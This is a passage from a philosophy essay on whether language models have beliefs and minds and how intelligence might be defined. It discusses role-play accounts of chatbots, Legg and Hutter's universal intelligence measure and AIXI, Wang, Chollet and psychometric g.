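Interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's, offers a simpler solution. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation of this kind is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. For example, someone who tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history can expect it to add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. Supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor makes this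 much easier to predict than tracing the network's calculations does. An interpretationist can then explain the invented name as philosophers usually explain a person's, by saying that GPT-4 intended it to refer to Robespierre.

Searle would reply that this intention, too, is only one that observers attribute to the model. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the case is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They take no position on whether the models are intelligent, and they note that many philosophers think spiders and fish have beliefs.

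### The actor and the part

If something intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it might have been the network or the assistant the user seemed to be talking to. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds separated the two in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant, though a user can ask for a pirate or a strict teacher instead. We can then say what the character believes and wants without saying that the network believes or wants the same things, just as we say Hamlet wants revenge without supposing that the actor does. In Toon's fictionalism, the people who describe a mind do the pretending, whereas in role play the pretence is in what the machine produces.

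Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a chatbot's character plausibly has a mind, and that the network that produces its words does not. They call this view realism about characters. By contrast, we usually assume that a character in a play has no mind. They assume, without trying to prove it, that to have beliefs and desires is to show real patterns of the kind Dennett described.

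They start with a case in which characters fail that test. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from what the queen wants. But he can predict it just as well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would behave, and this approach also lets him predict what Roberta does when she steps out of her part. Adding minds for the two characters explains nothing that the players' minds don't already explain, so there is no reason to give the queen a mind of her own.

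A chatbot's character would be like the queen if the network were like Roberta. Keeling and Street think the network isn't like her, because several copies or versions of it may contribute to one conversation. They also cite early evidence that when networks trained as assistants are not producing a dialogue, their responses don't make sense as those of an agent with beliefs and goals. Without a player behind the character, the best explanation of the conversation still involves two minds, but they are the user's and the character's.

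The character might instead exist only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him and that each man separately tries to predict Wilson's behaviour from the thoughts and feelings he imagines it has. They would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong. But two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can test this by making the request.

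The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion a user seems to talk to is an illusion, since a computer in Vancouver may produce one reply and a computer in Virginia the next. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any one copy of the network. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role several men take on in turn. This is a good answer if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, but not if they have to be states inside one particular machine. Keeling and Street also accept that we don't need to attribute minds to some simple characters. If a user types "You are a pirate", that instruction and the network's function of predicting text are enough to explain the pirate talk that follows.

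In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) also applies Dennett's test but finds that ChatGPT is more like a player. He asked it where the novelist Balzac got married. It answered that the wedding was in Berdychiv, that Balzac was not in Rome that day, and that an admirer who wanted to see the town should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks the only practical way to predict these answers is to credit the model with a belief about where the wedding was.

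But he sees no reason to think the model wants to inform anyone, since it has no needs that informing people would serve. The only desire he gives it is to play "the chat game" by producing replies that are cooperative by human standards, just as a chess computer wants only to play chess. If a user asks for verse or fiction, the request just changes the rules for that session. The pirate would then be like Roberta's queen, and the model like Roberta.

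Frankish ascribes more desires to people than to language models because what people say fits with much else that they do. His argument is therefore strongest for a system that only converses. Anthropic had Claude run a vending business, which involved more than conversation, and it would be hard to predict how Claude would run the business by assuming that it wants to play the chat game.

Whether the network or the character it plays would be intelligent depends on what intelligence is. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a schoolboy who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, and then a professor who corrects him. The boy has a false belief that the professor lacks. If being intelligent means having beliefs and desires that work together, then on Keeling and Street's view the two characters could be intelligent, but the network could not.

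If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, the network is a better candidate for it than the characters it plays, because it can multiply numbers whichever character it is playing. A novelist can write that her detective solved the case without working out how, but a network that plays a mathematician has to supply the proof. No character in a conversation can solve a problem unless the network can produce the solution. Keeling and Street's evidence that the network has no unified psychology doesn't show that it can't solve problems.

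### Two ways to explain the mind away

Other critics think neither the network nor the character has a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for arguing this. The robustness strategy compares a model to a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers or cheated. Likewise, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a detail, we should be less confident that it has the ability the problem was meant to test.

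Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be good evidence, but point out that the failures may have other explanations. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, which is more a problem with its input than with its reasoning.

Other failures look like human slips. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave the same answer to a version in which the boy's mother died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They often say two, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. This comparison can excuse isolated errors, but Grzankowski and colleagues allow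 that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

The etiological strategy, as they call it, appeals to causes. Critics who use it argue that we don't need to suppose a model has a mind, because its training or mechanism already explains what it does. This works only if the critic's explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two don't compete, because, as List also argued, a true description of a system's mechanism doesn't make a description of its goals false.

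The critic's explanation may not be better, either. "It is just predicting the next word" fits anything a language model might write, so it does little to help us predict what the model will write next. If we suppose instead that the model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability, and that prediction could be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that the critic's strategy works better against a model's claims about its own experiences, which its training can plausibly explain, as Shevlin also argued.

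Some critics argue that a model can't have a mind because of its history. Emily Bender and colleagues hold that language models can't understand text because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent what people think because this helps it predict what they write. People also disagree about whether understanding requires a particular kind of history.

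They conclude that neither strategy rules out every ascription of mental states to language models. Their cautious view allows us to ascribe beliefs in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is an internal state with the right content and effects on behaviour. They also think a coherent conversation gives us some reason to ascribe a mind unless we find a reason not to.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are warier of that starting point. They describe "linguistic pareidolia", a tendency to see a mind in fluent language much as people see faces in clouds, and suggest that a more coherent chatbot may only strengthen the illusion. This is a reasonable warning about impressions people form in conversation, but it has less force when a model produces a correct proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on users' impressions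 of the model.

### From training to ability

People who use the etiological strategy often argue that because developers trained the model only to predict text, it does nothing but predict text. The premise is false of today's chatbots because of their later training. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even for a model trained only to predict text.

The penalty that developers use in training helps show why. Suppose a model has to continue "34957 + 70764 =", the sum in Turing's sample dialogue, and has never seen the answer. If it has learned only that the answer is a six-digit number beginning with 1, and spreads its probability evenly over the 100,000 possibilities, its total penalty will be about 16.6 bits. If it can add, it can put nearly all its probability on 105721, and its penalty will be close to zero. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly point out that continuing "All men are mortal,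 Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic task as well as a text-prediction task.

Learning to add would improve the model's predictions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will learn. The model may pick up a shortcut that gets the first and last digits right and guesses the others, or it may memorise common sums and do badly on the rest. We can't tell from the training objective which of these has happened.

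A language model does nothing but predict, in the sense that its network outputs only probabilities for the next token. In the same sense, someone who plays chess by post does nothing but write down moves. That description fits strong and weak players alike, and it doesn't specify how they choose their moves.

Still, predicting what people write is different from getting things right. The answer in Turing's dialogue is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A model that predicted Turing's text perfectly would give his wrong answer, even if it could do the sum correctly. Likewise, a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes as well as their discoveries. When developers later train a model on sums that a computer can check, they reward it for the correct answer, whatever a person would have written.

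## The view that intelligence is successful prediction and adaptation

People who complain that a language model is only a predictor assume that predicting is a lesser thing than thinking. Some computer scientists reject that assumption. They think intelligence is the ability to predict what will happen and to act well on the prediction. Their case has four steps:

1. To act well in an unfamiliar world, an agent has to anticipate what its actions will lead to.
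2. It can do this only by finding regularities in what it has seen so far.
3. An agent that acts well in many very different worlds must therefore be good at finding and using many kinds of regularity.
4. Being good at this is all that the word "intelligence" stands for.

Step 1 applies only to unfamiliar worlds. A wind-up toy that turns back at the edge of a table acts well without anticipating anything, because its maker anticipated the edge. In a world that nobody prepared it for, the toy could succeed only by luck, and luck won't last through many different worlds. It is a separate question whether an agent that anticipates must contain a model of its world.

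Step 4 is the most disputed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) supported it by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and identifying their common features. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

But psychologists' definitions may be a poor guide to machines. The computer scientist Pei Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that these definitions leave out what all people share, which may include having beliefs and desires.

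### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Predicting data well is equivalent to describing them briefly. Suppose two people have copies of the same predictor, and one wants to send the other a text. After "She moved her queen out of", the predictor gives "danger" a probability of 1/2, "reach" 1/4, and "play" and "bounds" 1/8 each. The sender can give more probable words shorter codes, with 0 for "danger", 10 for "reach", 110 for "play" and 111 for "bounds". The receiver's predictor gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can work out the same codes and read the message.

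Encoding a word with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is also the penalty in a language model's training when that word comes next. If the probabilities are right, the next word takes 1.75 bits on average, whereas a code that gave all four words the same length would take 2. When the probabilities are not powers of 1/2, programmers can encode many words together and waste almost no bits.

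Conversely, anyone with a good code for English can turn it into predictions by treating a word with a three-bit code as having a 1/8 chance of coming next. So a program can't get better at compressing English without, in effect, getting better at predicting it.

Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to replace Turing's test with a test of text compression. In 2007, they estimated that the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, and that people, who can draw on general knowledge and follow an argument, could reach about 1 bit. The Hutter Prize, a compression contest, used a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, which would shrink to about 19 megabytes at the programs' rate and 12.5 at the human rate. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would predict which replies are likely at each point, so it could pass Turing's test by giving those replies.

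A fair test must also count the size of the predictor. Otherwise, someone could win by building a copy of the text into the predictor, which would show no more intelligence than Block's lookup table. Legg and Hutter also said it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. Chatbots, which began as text predictors, have since made that doubt look weaker. But Legg and Hutter's other objection still holds. A young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, and little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopaedia.

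### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It uses every computer program that would have produced the data seen so far, and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. It then combines the programs' predictions of what comes next according to their weights.

Solomonoff's predictor applies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, because they see the rule $2k$. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers but continues with 58. If the shortest program for the first rule had 20 bits and the shortest for the second had 50, the first would have about a billion times the weight.

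The predictor can succeed even if the world is complex. Suppose a program of $K$ bits produces an endless series of 0s and 1s. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong digit, which had at least half of the remaining weight. After $m$ mistakes, at most $2^{-m}$ of the weight is left. The correct program is never eliminated and has a weight of $2^{-K}$, so the predictor can make at most $K$ mistakes. If the correct program has 1,000 bits, the predictor will make no more than 1,000 mistakes, however long the series is.

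Nobody can build this predictor, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce the data. Real predictors can only approximate it.

### A score for every agent

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of agents that act, and proposed the formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed, done and received so far.
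- $\mu$ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going for the agent.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine.
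- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's score, is the sum of its weighted rewards over all the environments.

An environment can present an agent with almost any problem by giving rewards instead of instructions. Similarly, a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it a biscuit whenever it gets the trick right.

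IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very badly on this measure. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A simple program that tried actions and kept a table of the rewards would do better. Legg and Hutter welcome this result. They say that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

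AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It weights environments much as Solomonoff's predictor weights programs, then chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, or calculate any agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

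Legg and Hutter score an agent only on its performance, and say they don't care whether it gets its results from a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table. They give Searle a similar answer. If understanding makes no measurable difference to what the man in the Chinese room can do, it doesn't concern them in practice, and if it does make a difference, the score already reflects it. These answers are consistent, but they restate step 4 without defending it. Someone who is sure that Block's lookup table has no intelligence can take them as a reason to reject the definition.

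### Which worlds count most

The weights can determine which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in B, while an all-rounder earns 0.6 in A and 1 in B. If the shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 5, their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$. The specialist scores $1 \times 0.125 = 0.125$, and the all-rounder scores $0.6 \times 0.125 + 1 \times 0.03125$, or about 0.106.

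| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A has 3 bits and B has 5 | Score if A has 5 bits and B has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.144 |

Swapping the two lengths reverses the order, although neither agent has changed. The lengths depend on the reference machine, which works like a programming language. Chess takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for chess than in a language without one.

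The choice of machine makes little difference to Solomonoff's predictor. If the correct program is ten bits longer on a new machine, the limit on the predictor's mistakes rises by ten. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that intelligence scores have no such guarantee.

They chose a policy, which could be anything a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. They then designed a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment where the agent receives its normal rewards as long as it follows the policy, but never receives any reward again after departing from it once. If AIXI uses this machine, it starts out almost certain that departing from the policy would permanently end its rewards. It therefore follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. AIXI's belief may be wrong, but it would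 have to depart from the policy to find out.

For any such policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like, so a policy of doing nothing can count as almost perfectly intelligent. However we fix the measure, a version of AIXI built with the wrong reference machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

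Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which agent is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. One can fairly object that nobody would choose the machine in this proof, but such machines are hard to exclude on principle. We could require that a short program be enough to translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but then we would have to decide which machine is ordinary. The rigged machine can also be quite close to an ordinary one. If it has to keep AIXI to the policy whenever AIXI expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, programs for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on it.

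Ten bits matter much more to an agent than to a predictor because a predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed and can correct itself, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

One could avoid the problem by giving most weight to environments like ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with built-in knowledge of the earth do better here than the ideal agent, AIXI, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that does not favour human surroundings, and they suspected that people might not score very highly on it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, they would need another reason for giving simple worlds the most weight.

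### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang agrees that intelligence is a general ability, but thinks AIXI is a bad model of it. AIXI considers every possibility and picks the best, which few people would call an intelligent way to solve a problem. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

This means that the system has limited memory and speed, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need a timely answer, and that the tasks can be about anything. A nurse in a busy emergency ward works under these conditions. She can't examine everyone at once or wait for certainty, and she doesn't know what problem the next patient will have.

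Legg and Hutter think it is "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limited resources in the definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The example is a convincing argument against ranking agents by how few resources they use, but not against Wang's requirement that an intelligent system be able to cope when it doesn't have enough.

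His definition also leads to a different conclusion about Block's machine. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which defends the same definition, points out that a system with sufficient knowledge and resources does not need to adapt. Block's programmers stored an answer to everything the judge might say, so their machine never has to cope with anything unforeseen. Wang would call its ability computation, and he would use the word "instinct" for a similarly fixed ability in an animal.

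For Wang, the attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. Legg and Hutter give an example of how success can mislead. A man lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, a sensible player will say yes again, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging performance over many environments. Wang instead judges an adjustment by the system's past experience, whatever happens next.

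Crosby and Shevlin (2020) like much of Wang's definition but suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. It would be odd to praise a system's intelligence if it always adjusted sensibly but never became good at anything.

### Learning a lot from a little

The AI researcher François Chollet also distinguishes intelligence from success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knew. Skill is only the product of intelligence, and a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at many tasks and still be unable to handle a new one.

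Suppose two beginners reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided both started with the same knowledge. The comparison would be unfair if someone had given the first a book of openings.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. An experienced doctor who diagnoses a rare disease seems to be using her intelligence even if she learns nothing new that day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's ARC-AGI tests may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle. This is more a problem for the tests than for the definition, since other tasks could measure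 the same efficiency.

### What happens when training stops

Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's numbers before they release it. Whether this counts against its intelligence depends on the definition.

Whether a model's weights change as it adapts makes no difference to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They define an agent as a rule that takes in the whole history so far. AIXI is such a rule, and a network with fixed weights can be one too. If a user explains a new card game and a model with fixed weights plays better after losing a few hands, the improvement raises its rewards and therefore its score.

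A language model has a weaker claim to intelligence under Wang's definition. He describes ordinary machine learning as using a learning algorithm to produce a finished model, which then serves as an algorithm for solving problems. Such a model seems to have fixed abilities. But Wang's own system, NARS, also has built-in rules of inference that mostly stay the same, while its beliefs change with experience. A defender of language models could say that the network's weights are like those rules and that the conversation supplies the changing beliefs.

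The comparison is limited because most of a language model's knowledge is stored in its numerical weights. If a fact it learned in training goes out of date, a user can correct it, but the next user will still get the old fact. Such a model adapts within a conversation but not from one conversation to the next. Adding software that saves notes and supplies them in later conversations makes the combined system more adaptive.

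Chollet's definition gives a model less credit for a skill the more training it needed to acquire it. Someone who heard 15,000 words a day would have heard about 110 million by the age of twenty, while developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens, roughly ten thousand times as many or more. The person also inherited a good deal from evolution, which the definition counts as built-in knowledge. Even so, a model earns little credit for answering the kinds of questions that filled its training text. It earns more for learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples, and how much more depends on how unfamiliar the task was.

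### From cells to language models

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, holds a bold recent version of the view. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he recalls that in 2021 Google's language model LaMDA unexpectedly appeared to show that training a very good next-word predictor produces a real AI. The book's online edition, from the think tank Antikythera, introduces his explanation, which is the hypothesis that prediction *is* intelligence.

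According to a Berkman Klein Center summary, he begins with life, drawing on John von Neumann's idea from around 1950 that general computation is at the heart of any living system. According to the same summary, researchers have watched lifelike behaviour emerge from randomness in artificial life experiments. MIT's Poggio Lab describes his view of intelligence as a kind of prediction that doesn't depend on any particular material and is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI.

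Brains evolved later. *Hydra*, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves, shows little sign of learning in experiments, but Agüera y Arcas notes that each of its cells constantly regulates itself to stay responsive. As more complicated brains evolved, animals acquired more sophisticated ways to learn. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects an earlier prediction using a later one. A chess player who thought she was winning but three moves later thinks she is losing can lower her opinion of the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

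According to the Penguin Random House description of the book, some neuroscientists have long held that the brain evolved precisely to predict the future. In detailed versions of this hypothesis, the brain continually predicts sensory signals and uses the mismatches to correct itself. People notice such a mismatch when they come downstairs in the dark and step down for a stair that isn't there. If the hypothesis is right, brains and language models both learn largely by reducing prediction errors.

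*Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025) quotes Agüera y Arcas as writing, "Few mainstream authors claim that AI is 'real' intelligence," and adding, "I do." A reviewer on Open Forum credits Agüera y Arcas with opening up the subject as widely as possible, but asks for less assertiveness and more cool thinking.

That is partly a complaint about tone, but the argument also has a gap. The history of life and brains could show that all intelligent things predict, but equating prediction with intelligence also requires showing that everything that predicts well is intelligent. A tide table predicts the height of the sea a year ahead, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. The natural reply is that a tide table predicts only one thing, while the claim is about *general* prediction. This is more plausible, but it makes generality part of the definition, which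 then has to specify how much generality is enough.

### Predicting without wanting anything

Even a perfectly general predictor might have no desires. If Block is right that intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires, a predictor without desires would not be intelligent, even if it had beliefs.

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but think its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They therefore add rewards, and insist that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

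Supporters of the prediction view can answer that it is easy to turn predictions into actions. If a system can predict what an expert would do next, someone only has to carry out the predicted action. Language models play chess and write programs in roughly this way. But the system then succeeds because the actions it predicts are aimed at the expert's goals.

Leike and Hutter's misled AIXI suggests a deeper problem. As it follows its policy, it learns to correctly predict the rewards of its own actions, but it may keep acting badly forever because it never learns what rewards other actions would have brought. An agent therefore needs more than good predictions of what it will see to act well. It also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently and have some way to rank the outcomes.

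Legg and Hutter put the ranking in the environment, which supplies the rewards, although they admit that in people it is internal, as when a burn hurts. They can't simply leave it to the agent, because an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. The objection therefore defeats the claim that intelligence is only prediction, but not Legg and Hutter's definition, which includes goals.

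### Thermostats and evolution

The view may also count too many things as intelligent. On Legg and Hutter's measure, every agent, even a brick, scores more than zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter mention a natural remedy in which the weights are chosen so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2, and other agents are compared with that score.

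A thermostat might beat the random agent in worlds where its one reaction happens to help, but it would do badly in most others. It would therefore have a very small amount of intelligence. Some people will accept that, but others will want a sharper line between things that have intelligence and things that don't. On Wang's view, the thermostat has none, because it reacts in the same way however long it runs.

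Evolution is a harder case, because it adapts and has produced eyes, wings and brains. Agüera y Arcas can welcome the conclusion that evolution is intelligent, since he thinks intelligence is as old as life. Wang excludes evolution by requiring that a system adapt within its own lifetime. Someone could object that a species lasts for many generations, so it does adapt within its lifetime. Wang's better reason is that mutations don't depend on what the species has been through. Experience only affects which mutations survive, whereas a child who burns herself on a stove avoids it because of the burn.

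Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if we judged intelligence solely by survival or number of offspring. Their own definition avoids this conclusion by requiring success at many different goals.

### Good predictions from shallow regularities

A system can also predict well for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In English, "the" often follows "of", and a program can use thousands of such patterns to predict words without understanding what a text is about.

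The compression test can hide a failure to follow the plot of a story. Suppose a good predictor can compress a thousand-word detective story to 6,000 bits, and only ten of the words depend on having worked out who the murderer is. A second predictor that has not worked this out spreads its probability evenly over sixteen suspects each time. It needs 4 extra bits for each of those ten words, or 40 in all, so its total is less than 1% worse. Anyone comparing the averages would hardly notice the difference, although those ten words are the part of the task that requires following the plot.

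Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar weakness. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight, so an agent's score depends mostly on how it handles very simple environments. Leike and Hutter also prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to any other agent's score by copying its actions from a lookup table for a limited number of steps and then repeating a single action forever, because the later rewards are too small to matter. An agent can therefore score highly using a method that will eventually fail completely.

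Defenders of the view can reply that shallow regularities fail when conditions change. If someone rewrites the story so that the butler is innocent, only a predictor that follows the plot will still predict correctly. This is a good reply, but it means that success under ordinary conditions isn't the right evidence, and researchers have to test a system where the shallow regularities point to the wrong answer. Chollet's emphasis on how far new tasks differ from old ones helps here, because a system that relies on shortcuts will need a lot of new experience whenever they stop working.

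### Whether the score states a fact

The view is realist about intelligence. The reward a machine would collect in a given set of environments is a fact about the machine, whether or not anyone finds it useful to call the machine intelligent. The view doesn't require realism about beliefs and desires, since Legg and Hutter's formula mentions neither.

The dependence on a reference machine doesn't make the view instrumentalist, either. A fish is well adapted to the sea and badly adapted to the land, and both are facts about the fish. Similarly, a machine may be highly intelligent relative to one weighting of environments but not another. There may therefore be no answer to which of two machines is more intelligent unless we specify a weighting. If we choose one because it suits human purposes, the ranking depends partly on our interests.

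Our interests also affect which definition we adopt. Wang says that no working definition of AI is the correct one, and that we should choose among them by how close they are to ordinary usage and how exact, simple and fruitful they are. But once we have chosen a definition, our interests don't affect whether a particular machine meets it.

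## What an intelligence score measures

Psychologists settled on a working definition of intelligence a century ago, when they had tests that ranked people but did not agree on what the tests measured. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. A foot rule measures length, which we know how to pick out in soldiers or in bricks, and he thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure.

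The psychologist Edwin Boring (1923), in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, accepted a narrow definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered it only as a starting point, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and he wished they had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He saw no contradiction in some competent army surgeons having scored low, because they had the knowledge and skill their work required and the tests measured something else.

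An instrumentalist could stop at Boring's definition, but a realist will ask which differences between people make some score higher than others.

### One factor behind several tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, contributes to all the scores. *g* is a latent variable, which means that researchers infer it from how test scores vary together instead of observing it directly.

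Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. On Spearman's model, each person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which expresses how strongly the score depends on *g*, and $e_i$ covers luck and any ability that only this test requires. If all scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42.

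Researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations. Here, the square of vocabulary's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is also the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that *g* accounts for. The shares for arithmetic and puzzles are 0.49 and 0.36, so *g* accounts for about half of the variance across the three tests.

Three correlations are a weak check on the model, because researchers can nearly always find three loadings that fit them. Adding a fourth test makes the check stricter. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three tests should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, so 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168. The model requires these three products to be equal, and real scores could easily violate that requirement.

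In people, the general factor predicts job performance, education and health (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Boring compared the general factor to power in physics. A special ability is like a machine that needs power to run, and we can observe the power only through some machine.

### Three readings of the factor

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, asked what someone who uses such a model has to believe about the latent variable. They compared three views:

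- An operationalist thinks that *g* is nothing more than a weighted sum of the scores, a numerical trick for summarising them.
- A constructivist thinks that *g* is something people have made up, which need not exist apart from the measuring. The model has to fit the scores but doesn't have to be true.
- A realist thinks that *g* exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that differences in *g* produce differences in scores.

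Testers often give harder questions to stronger candidates and then place everyone on one scale. Operationalism has trouble accounting for this practice, because if a concept is just the procedure for measuring it, every set of questions defines its own intelligence and no two tests can measure the same thing. Borsboom and colleagues think instrumentalism has a similar difficulty, since it gives no reason for weighting the scores one way rather than another and doesn't explain why the predictions work.

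They also argue that a tester can be wrong about who is more intelligent only if there is something to be wrong about. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The tester concludes that he is more intelligent but may be mistaken, and the theory of testing even provides the probability of such a mistake.

A third argument is that psychologists' models of intelligence make sense only if *g* exists, because they treat people's test answers as depending on it. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a summary that sociologists calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises someone's status, rather than higher status causing the pay rise.

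These arguments are about what users of the model assume, which may be false. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test items. The results fit a standard testing model perfectly, even though they don't reflect any ability.

The argument from error also does not establish realism about *g*. Suppose "Jane's intelligence" just means the average score she would get on ten thousand tests of this general sort. A tester who has given her three of them can be wrong about that average. But the average is a fact about a pattern in her performance, of the kind Dennett would call real, whether or not any single quantity produces the pattern.

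### The same table without a common cause

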